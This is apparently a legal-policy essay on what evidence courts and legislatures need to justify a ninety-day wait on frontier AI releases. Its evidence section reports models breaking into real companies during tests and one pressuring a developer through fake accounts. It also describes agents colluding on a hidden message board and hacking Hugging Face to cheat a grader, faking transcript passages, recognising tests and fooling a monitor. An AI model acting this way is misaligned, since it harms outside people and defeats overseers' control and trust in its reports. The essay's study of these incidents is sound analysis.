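The two camps therefore agree on a good deal and disagree mainly about restrictions adopted in the meantime. In the ninety-day rule, the independent test is a process requirement that would produce evidence, but the wait is a substantive restriction because it keeps a product off the market. Casper and colleagues' argument supports the test much more strongly than the wait. They may underestimate the legal difficulty of process rules, since a duty to publish a risk assessment can face strict scrutiny as compelled speech.

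### Decision rules that need no probability

A legislature that does not want to wait can choose among several rules, of which the precautionary principle is the most familiar. In the mild version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version removes an excuse for delay but does not specify when to act. A stronger version, which a group of scientists and activists issued at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens harm and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

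The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including the precaution itself. It would forbid the ninety-day rule because a delay can also cause harm. The philosopher Daniel Steel answers that a precaution must pass the same test used to justify it. The state must therefore require the same evidence for harm from the delay as for harm from the model, whether that is a plausible story or some scientific support.

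Under maximin, the decision maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. With the invented figures from the cost-of-error example, the worst outcome costs $102 billion under the rule and $200 billion without it, so a decision maker using maximin would adopt the rule. The choice would be the same if the delay cost $90 billion instead of $2 billion. The economist John Harsanyi thought this kind of reasoning absurd, because someone who followed it would turn down a much better job in another city on the grounds that the plane there might crash.

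Defenders reply that maximin applies only under special conditions, which the philosopher John Rawls set out in 1971. The decision maker must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and face an alternative with an outcome that is hard to accept. Stephen Gardiner, who applied these conditions to environmental policy, added that the threat must be realistic. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet for AI, because a model might help cure diseases. A 90-day wait comes closer to meeting it than a ban does, because it would delay most of the benefits by three months rather than prevent them.

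Sunstein's own proposal for catastrophic harm is that officials should take even very unlikely catastrophes seriously. When nobody can estimate the probability, they should consider buying a margin of safety against the worst cases. How much to buy depends on what it costs and what society gives up. A legislature might pay $2 billion, but not $50 billion, for protection against a $200 billion loss.

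Nobody can say what insurance is worth without some idea of the odds. Sunstein also warns that a new technology may have an unknown chance of enormous benefits, which a focus on the worst case leaves out. The best reply is that the principle still helps to rank precautions. If two measures protect equally well against the same catastrophe, the state should choose the cheaper one, and it can set a limit on spending through ordinary politics.

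Another approach is robustness, in which analysts test each policy in many scenarios and look for one that does tolerably well in all of them. Robert Lempert and others at RAND, a research organization, developed this method for long-term policy. The table applies it to the three policies from the earlier example, again with invented figures, and shows the net gain per model for three probabilities that a model is dangerous.

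| Policy | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 90 days for every model | −$1.9 billion | −$1.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| 30 days, and 60 more after an alarm | −$0.7 billion | $0.1 billion | $7.2 billion |

The shorter delay is never more than about $0.8 billion worse than the best policy. The full 90 days can be $1.9 billion worse, and not delaying at all can be $8 billion worse. An official could therefore choose the shorter delay without deciding which probability is right.

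Critics object that the answer depends on who picks the scenarios. If the table included a probability of 20%, the shorter delay would gain $2.9 billion less than the full 90-day delay, and the full delay would be the more robust choice. The table also assumes that the test catches 80% of dangerous models, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. If the test caught only 20%, the shorter delay would gain about $1.2 billion at a probability of 10%, compared with $8 billion for the full delay.

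The state can answer part of this objection by publishing its scenarios and letting developers and critics add their own. The analysis would then at least show which assumptions matter. Here, the quality of the test matters about as much as the probability of danger and is much easier to investigate.

### Precaution with a floor in European law

European courts have had to work out how to apply the precautionary principle. The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (T-13/99), which the EU's Court of First Instance decided in 2002. The case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave livestock to make them grow faster. The Council of the EU withdrew the drug's authorization in 1998 because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health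 in Denmark, which had already banned the drug.

The court upheld the ban. It ruled that the authorities need not wait until the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent. But they may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, and the scientific data available at the time must adequately support their concern. They also need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. The Council could depart from its committee's conclusion, provided it gave reasons of comparable scientific weight.

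*Pfizer* distinguishes whether a risk has enough scientific support, which experts must address and a court can review, from how much risk society should accept. The second question is a political choice, and the court gave the authorities wide discretion over it, although they may not insist on zero risk.

In 2013 the European Commission restricted the use of three neonicotinoid insecticides on crops that attract bees, after the EU's food safety agency had identified high risks to bees and gaps in the data. Bayer and Syngenta sued, and in 2018 the General Court (formerly the Court of First Instance) upheld the restrictions. The Commission had to show that the insecticides no longer met the conditions for approval, but it could do so with solid evidence that raised reasonable doubts about their safety. The EU's highest court rejected Bayer's appeal in 2021 and confirmed that the precautionary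 principle does not require an exhaustive risk assessment.

On the same day in 2018, the General Court annulled most of the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, in a case brought by BASF, because the Commission had not compared the consequences of restricting it with those of doing nothing. Regulators are therefore also expected under European law to consider the drawbacks of precaution.

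The ninety-day rule would probably meet the minimum standard of evidence in *Pfizer* if it covered models like the one that switched off its monitoring 40 times in 1,000 trials. The data on that behavior are real, although the link from the behavior to a catastrophe is weaker than the link from resistant bacteria to human disease. A rule that delayed every large model, without test results suggesting that large models are dangerous, would be based on a risk much closer to hypothetical. After the fipronil case, the regulator would also need to estimate what the delay would cost.

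### Who should decide how cautious to be

Under all of these rules, a decision maker still has to choose how pessimistic to be. Vermeule represents this choice as a number, α, between 0 and 1, which is the weight given to the worst case. Maximin sets α at 1. For the ninety-day rule, the weighted cost of applying the rule is 102α + 2(1 − α) billion dollars, and the weighted cost of permitting the release is 200α billion dollars. The rule is better if α is above 0.02. This matches the 2% probability threshold because, with only two possible outcomes, α has the same role in the formula as a probability. An agency that cannot find the probability in the evidence has to choose α itself.

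Vermeule concludes that courts should let the agency choose. An agency may have no first-order reason, meaning a reason to prefer one option to another, and still have a good second-order reason to pick one. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission once had to decide how securities law applied to a type of annuity, and it believed that legal uncertainty was worse for competition than either answer. A judge who demands a better reason is asking for something that does not exist, and insisting on worst-case assumptions only replaces the agency's arbitrary choice with another one.

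In *Thin Rationality Review*, Gersen and Vermeule (2016) argue that the U.S. Supreme Court already works this way. They counted 64 decisions since the Court's 1982 term on whether an agency had acted arbitrarily, and the agency lost only five. They think *Baltimore Gas*, the nuclear waste case, describes the law better than *State Farm* does. These cases may not be representative, since litigants choose which cases to bring and the justices choose which to hear. Agencies have also done less well in the D.C. Circuit, which hears many of these disputes.

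The same uncertainty is also an argument for closer review, because an agency's pessimism is hard to expose as a pretext when nobody can show that it is wrong. An official could be pessimistic about a disfavored company's models and optimistic about a rival's. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the government had discretion to add a citizenship question to the census, but sent the decision back because the official reason for it was contrived. Lenient review might also discourage agencies from doing research, since research could reduce the uncertainty that earns them deference.

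Vermeule partly accepts the point about research and would have courts check that agencies have gathered enough information. But he would have courts defer to the agency if the value of further research is uncertain. With AI it often will be, so this check could be weak.

The question may reach the courts fairly soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

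Suppose an agency adopts the 90-day rule and a developer objects that the evidence supports 90 days no better than 75 or 100. Lenient review seems right here. An evaluation takes about six weeks, developers need time to fix the problems it finds, and a fixed number lets everyone plan. The agency therefore has a good reason to pick a number in that range, and a judge has no better way to pick it.

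Closer review makes more sense for how the agency reached its decision. A judge doesn't need to know much about machine learning to ask whether the agency ran inexpensive tests that might have narrowed the uncertainty, and whether it treated similar models alike. The judge should look even more closely if the agency extends the wait for a single model, because such a decision can spare companies that officials favor, which a general rule would also burden. If the agency held back one developer's model but allowed the release of a rival's with the same test results, uncertainty could not explain the difference.

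This debate is about administrative law. But if the developer persuades a court that the rule restricts speech and that strict scrutiny applies, the state bears the risk of uncertainty under *Brown*, and the agency largely loses its freedom to choose how pessimistic to be.

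## Weighing the evidence that exists about frontier models

The ninety-day rule has so far rested on an invented test result. A legislature that passed the rule in December 2026 could cite real evidence instead, including several cases in which models broke into other organizations' computers. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies the rule would restrict, or from outsiders to whom those companies gave access.

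Evidence about a danger can show that it is possible, how likely it is, or how severe it would be, but few pieces of evidence show more than one of these.

| Kind of evidence | What it supports best | How opponents attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Possibility: the least that a model can do | Ability is not harm |
| Simulated scenarios | Possibility | The setting is artificial |
| Controlled studies of novices | Probability, for the tasks and models studied | Small samples, old models |
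| Real incidents | Possibility, and severity up to the harm that occurred | Unusual conditions, incomplete investigations |
| Companies' risk reports | Facts that the company would rather not admit | Self-interest |
| Outside reviews | How far to trust the company's evidence | Limited access and independence |
| Expert forecasts | A rough range of probabilities for AI as a whole | No track record, nothing about a particular model |

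### Capability tests and simulations

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model METR had previously tested could complete. METR could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities because it did not have enough hard tasks ready. It still judged, partly from information Anthropic provided, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In a November summary, METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than another recent Anthropic model on tasks whose results can be checked. Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit the summary.

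A model that passes a capability test can do the task, but one that fails might pass with better instructions or tools, so these tests are more useful to a state that wants to prove an ability than to a developer that wants to rule one out. The developer's best reply is that an ability doesn't establish that the model will cause harm. For example, METR (2026) noted in a June progress report that agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) can recreate complex programs that would take people weeks. A judge would want to know how that ability could lead to a specific harm, such as an attack on a power grid.

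Simulations come closer to harmful conduct. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe experimental scenarios in which models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. This shows that the models can behave in these ways, but not how often they would, since researchers choose scenarios likely to expose a failure.

In a federal trial, the judge also screens expert testimony for reliability. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the judge considers whether anyone can test the expert's method, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether specialists accept it. An evaluator who publishes the tasks and the scoring should do fairly well on these criteria. Evaluators have a good scientific reason to keep a test secret, since models could otherwise train on it, but secrecy makes their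 testimony harder to defend in court.

### The laboratory trial on biological risk

The best controlled evidence on biological risk comes from a randomized trial that the research organization Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus. One group could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports that four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

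The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial shows that a very large effect, such as a fivefold one, was unlikely for the models and tasks tested. A developer would cite it as proof that AI doesn't help, but that overstates the result because so few people finished in either group that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The models are also several generations old.

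Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4, in which people only planned how to acquire a biological weapon, gave a more worrying result. Models may help more with planning than with laboratory work. If so, people who already have laboratory training could gain the most, and the Active Site trial provides little evidence about them.

None of these studies measures severity, but the state can prove severity from history, since the 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people. It can also prove that some people have bad intentions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven categories. Such cases show that people made attempts, but not how close anyone came to a weapon or how many attempts the company missed.

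### Anthropic's models in other people's systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them with access. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the anti-hacking filters that Anthropic puts on its released products.

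In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it recognized they were real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other systems after it could not abort its task.

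In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation after rerunning parts of the episodes with altered evidence. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the signs of a real internet connection were clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

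These experiments are unusually good evidence of cause because a researcher can rerun a model through the same situation with one detail changed. California would have needed to do roughly the same with a year of a teenager's life in *Brown*, which is impossible. The assessment is also useful to a state because a party at trial can generally use its opponent's own statements as evidence, while a company that wants to rely on its own report usually has to produce a witness whom the other side can cross-examine.

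In its defense, Anthropic says in the same document that the models stuck to their assigned task, never worked with other agents and never tried to hide what they had done. It thinks such incidents are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells a model to conduct a cyberattack. It also found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

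In a separate incident at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 test runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one episode in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

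### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's models caused a much larger incident in July 2026, while the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, another safety organization, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had managed to communicate. They turned an internal software repository into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

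The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the answers, but believed that the grading software would also check how they had obtained them. They broke into Hugging Face to look for a way around that check, but OpenAI's version of the software had no such check. In the process, they gained complete control of at least one server and obtained credentials for others, as well as some private data.

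The OpenAI incident is strong evidence that AI agents can behave dangerously. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws, divided up the work, and attacked an outside company without any person telling them to. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". The incident is much weaker evidence of how severe the harm would be. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that the immediate consequences were limited, and that similar behavior inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. The state would have to prove severity separately.

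The investigation can also be challenged. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as "often-unreliable". About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that the agents had successfully faked. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, add that the investigators had no access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents, and that OpenAI decided which dates they could examine. METR stood by its findings, but acknowledged that it had kept in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when it drafted the report.

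First accounts of an incident can also be wrong. Booth wrote in July that the stolen information had helped the models score higher, but OpenAI concluded in August that the attack had not improved their scores. If a state legislates within days of an incident, the factual record behind its law may be outdated by the time a judge reads it.

The public record is also probably incomplete. No law required OpenAI to disclose this incident. Booth notes that California and New York require companies to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

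### From incidents to a rate

A state arguing about probability could calculate several different rates from these incidents. Anthropic's first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 run in 23,500. In the British tests, the rate was 9 in 43, or 21%, with a plausible range of about 11% to 35%. When Anthropic simulated one of the situations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

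The figures differ so much because they measure different things. The first covers several models, and most of the runs probably gave them no reason to attack anyone outside the test. The last comes from a task with no permitted solution. A judge could accept all of the figures and still not know how often a released model would do the same for a customer. But customers use models for authorized security work, so the test conditions are somewhat similar to ordinary use.

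Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. In an audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses these figures and objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. XenoSpectrum reports a related dispute between Anthropic and the British institute over whether newer models did better in the institute's scenario because of improved training or because they recognized it as a test.

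Developers can use the same problem in their own defense by arguing that a model that attacks a system it believes is simulated might behave well when it knows that people could get hurt. Anthropic gave this explanation in July. The experiments behind its September assessment make the argument much harder to use for Mythos 5, although it may still be true of other models.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

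Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14 and covering the period up to July 15, is the most detailed argument by a developer that its models are safe enough. In it, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims or habits its developer did not intend.

Anthropic's argument rests on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from narrower misalignment. If a model were severely misaligned in all its behavior, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report lists limitations, including that models may recognize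 tests more often than the company believes.

A company's report is most convincing when it discloses something damaging to the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to Anthropic's disclosure that it had not run those filters on its contractors' conversations for about eleven months, until April 2026. The disclosure shows that a safeguard can be missing for a long time at a company that has publicly committed to it, though it doesn't show that a contractor misused a model. A state could fairly ask what less forthcoming developers would find if they looked.

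METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' still-limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its training to make models behave well.

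They agreed with the report's conclusion but doubted much of the argument for it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

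A critic can question the review on several grounds. It was fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed none, and the reviewers said that its comments had not changed their conclusions.

In court, the developer would quote the review to argue that independent experts agreed the risk was low, and the state would quote it to argue that the same experts did not trust the methods used to show it. Both would be quoting accurately, so the result could depend on who carries the burden of proof.

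The quotation helps the developer less than it seems to, because a 3% chance of a catastrophe is "low" in the everyday sense but above the 2% threshold calculated from the consequences of error. An argument from limited capabilities also becomes outdated as models improve. This one concerned the models of mid-July, and METR has since found that Mythos 5.2 is substantially more capable than an earlier model. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but said they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

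Redactions also make the evidence harder to weigh. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A judge who reads the published version has to trust METR, much as other readers do.

The expert forecasts described earlier provide numbers, but only for AI as a whole. A state can use them to show that experts take the danger seriously, but it should not use them to prove anything about the developer's model.

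### Whether the rule would reduce the danger

The state has to show both that the danger is real and that its rule would reduce it. For the ninety-day rule, the state's case is weaker on the second point.

The rule restricts release, but all of the incidents happened during tests run by or for a developer or a government. OpenAI never intended to release the model that mainly drove the attack on Hugging Face, so the rule would not have applied to it. Outside testing could add to the danger. Evaluators often turn off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and an outside partner built the misconfigured tests in which Anthropic's models reached the internet.

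A test before release might also miss the fault. Anthropic admits that its own audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. An independent evaluator might have thought of such an exercise, but nobody has shown that evaluators regularly find what developers miss. The original version of the rule also requires a test but not a good result.

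Some evidence supports the state. The British institute's tests exposed dangerous conduct in Mythos 5. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident only after it began assembling transcripts to share with METR, which suggests that outside scrutiny can improve a company's own search. But these are single examples in which access by outsiders was what helped, and neither shows that a 90-day wait adds anything.

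Other measures have better support. According to Anthropic, a requirement to isolate tests from the internet would have prevented the four incidents it assessed. Anthropic's filters would have stopped the three incidents it studied closely, but one of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the setting as a simulation. OpenAI's experience also supports better monitoring, since an internal team noticed some of the unauthorized activity in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

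### The ninety-day rule on the actual record

Suppose the state defends the original rule with all of this evidence, and the developer replies with METR's best guess, the Active Site trial and Anthropic's findings about its filters.

The state wins under rational basis review because legislators could reasonably believe that an outside evaluator would notice something Anthropic's audits missed. The developer's evidence hardly matters, since the value of outside testing is at least debatable.

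Where a federal agency has written the rule under a statute about models that "may endanger public safety", and Congress has specified the substantial evidence standard, the agency can support a finding that some models may endanger the public by breaking into computer systems. Two developers have admitted that this has happened, and the contrary evidence does not defeat the finding. The agency would be unwise to claim that a catastrophe is likely, since nothing in the record supports that.

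The rule is more likely to fail because of its reasoning. The agency must explain why it delays releases when the harm occurred in testing, and why it did not simply require isolated tests and working filters. Ignoring those options would repeat the mistakes in *State Farm* and the asbestos case. The agency also can't safely rely on conclusions whose supporting evidence Anthropic has redacted. The length of the wait is easier to defend. Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the four incidents runs for an initial eight weeks, so 90 days is a plausible time for a serious evaluation and some repairs.

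**Intermediate scrutiny.** The state's proof of harm is stronger in one respect than the government's was in *TikTok*. The Court gave no example there of China obtaining data through the app, whereas models have already broken into real companies. The harm is therefore "real, not merely conjectural", at least if the state defines it as unauthorized intrusion.

The state would have difficulty showing that the law alleviates the harm directly and materially. It would argue that a released model runs in far more places than a model being tested, and that an evaluator can find dangerous behavior before it spreads. The developer would answer that its filters block this behavior and that earlier tests failed to predict it. The duty to test would probably survive, because it produces information that the state can't get otherwise. A court could uphold the wait or strike it down, and would be more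 likely to strike it down if the state had never considered requiring filters or a limited release.

The rule fails under **strict scrutiny**. If the state describes the problem as catastrophe, it has to rely on forecasts, a laboratory trial without a significant result, and a review whose authors thought the risk was low. Under *Brown*, the state bears the risk of that uncertainty. If the state describes the problem as intrusion into computer systems, it can prove the problem, partly with better experiments than California's video game studies. But it must then show that isolated tests and mandatory filters would not be enough, and the best evidence on that question, from Anthropic's assessment, favors the developer.

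## Matching the severity of a restriction to the strength of its evidence

The evidence about frontier models is much stronger for requiring tests than for imposing a 90-day wait. A legislature can account for this by demanding more evidence for harsher measures. Slight evidence of danger would be enough to make developers disclose what they know. Mandatory testing would need more evidence, a conditional delay more still, and a prohibition the most.

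### Why harsher measures need more evidence

Under the cost-of-error formula, a cheap measure needs less evidence than an expensive one. But when several measures are available, the state should compare each one with the next milder one, not with doing nothing. The figures below are invented and assume, as before, that a dangerous release causes $200 billion of harm.

| Measure | Cost | Harm prevented if the model is dangerous | Worth adding if the probability of danger is above |
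|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | $10 million | $2 billion | 0.5% |
| Mandatory testing | $200 million | $20 billion | 1.1% |
| Testing and a 90-day delay | $2 billion | $100 billion | 2.25% |
| Prohibition | $60 billion | $200 billion | 58% |

The delay costs $1.8 billion more than testing alone and prevents $80 billion more harm, so its threshold is 1.8 ÷ 80, or 2.25%. A harsh measure is harder to justify when a milder one works well. If testing alone prevented $60 billion of harm, the delay would add only $40 billion of protection and its threshold would double to 4.5%.

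These thresholds are probabilities, but the state needs evidence to defend its estimate of the risk. With a few incidents and a divided panel of experts, it might persuade a judge that the risk exceeds 0.5%, but it could not show that the risk exceeds 58%.

Lighter rules also produce the evidence needed to justify heavier ones. A year of mandatory testing would show how often independent evaluators find serious faults that developers missed. The lack of that data is the main gap in the case for the ninety-day rule. And a state that has tried milder measures can explain to a court why they were not enough, which Massachusetts could not do in *McCullen*.

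Tying restrictions to evidence may lead developers to stop looking for problems, because bad results would bring heavier rules. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that companies required to report their risk assessments have a reason to skip them or do them badly, unless the law sets minimum requirements. Even the lightest rule should therefore specify some tests.

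### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047 in 2024, was near the top of this scale. The bill would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models and required safety protocols before training began, a way to shut each model down, yearly outside audits, and incident reports within 72 hours, according to *California's SB 53*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The San Francisco news site Mission Local recounts that eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical".

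Many of the reasons Newsom (2024) gave in *SB 1047 Veto Message* concerned which models the bill covered, although the veto is best known for its demand for an empirical basis. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computation, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. More evidence about catastrophic risk would not have answered these objections, and the law he signed a year later also relies on a computation threshold.

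After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report, published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill. They argued that evidence should include modeling, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, as well as harm that has already happened. Randomized trials can often be required in medicine, but they thought the science of testing AI was too immature for such a requirement. They recommended policies that would produce better evidence, including published safety information, outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and reporting of harmful incidents.

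SB 53 followed in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by trusting companies to manage their risks while giving the government ways to check their claims. The checks are fairly weak. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) notes that legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before the final vote. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

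The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

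The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes property losses above $1 billion. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The definition does not specify how likely the harm must be. It also applies the marginal-risk argument by excluding harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form.

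Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds of incident:

1. Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
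4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

So although the law defines catastrophic risk by what might happen, three of its four reporting triggers wait until someone has been hurt.

### What SB 53 has produced so far

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The next month, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this. The company had published a framework before any law required one, so SB 53 changed its position by making departures from that framework illegal.

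The reporting duty has produced little that the public can see. At a hearing on August 10, a state emergency official said that the breach of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Developers file reports through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the law exempts those reports from public-records requests. The state's first anonymized summary is not due until 2027.

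Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that the breach was arguably not reportable. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could apply, and public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had hidden what they did. METR later found faked passages in some transcripts, so deception would now be easier to show. The developer could still argue that a break-in with limited damage does not demonstrate a materially increased risk of mass deaths.

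An earlier version of the bill might have covered it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 draft included loss of control that damaged property, as well as deception without proof of increased risk. The final version raised the threshold for a duty that places little burden on companies. Arnold and Llerena instead propose broad triggers for light reports and narrow ones for burdensome disclosures. This seems right, because officials often can't tell whether an incident shows a serious danger until they have the report.

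California changed course mainly because of companies' voluntary disclosures. In August OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked the state to expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cited AI agents that had hacked other companies and requested advice on reporting loss-of-control incidents, verifying companies' safety documents and requiring a "kill switch". The kill switch idea came from SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

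The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes recommendations that arrived in November. They call for state-set safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap AI systems that design their own successors. The legislature has not enacted these proposals. If it did, California would have moved most of the way up the scale of severity in about two years.

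### When a disclosure duty faces a harder test than a ban

Under American constitutional law, judges choose a tier of scrutiny according to the right a law affects, and only then consider how heavy the burden is or how serious the danger. A severe restriction can therefore need less evidence than a mild one. Minnesota could ban a whole type of milk container on a debatable theory, but California could not enforce a rule requiring companies to write confidential risk assessments. If a court treats a chatbot as an ordinary product, a permanent ban on releasing it would get lenient rational basis review, while a duty to publish one page of opinion about its catastrophic risk could get strict scrutiny.

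The state may therefore need its best evidence for its mildest measure, which it would normally adopt first in order to collect evidence.

This arrangement has a principled defense. The tiers for speech guard against officials who want to control what people say, which a law can do without imposing much expense. Courts leave most economic burdens to politics, where a company facing an expensive ban can lobby against it. The defense is less convincing when a law requires a report on test results, because few people would regard that requirement as an attempt to control opinion.

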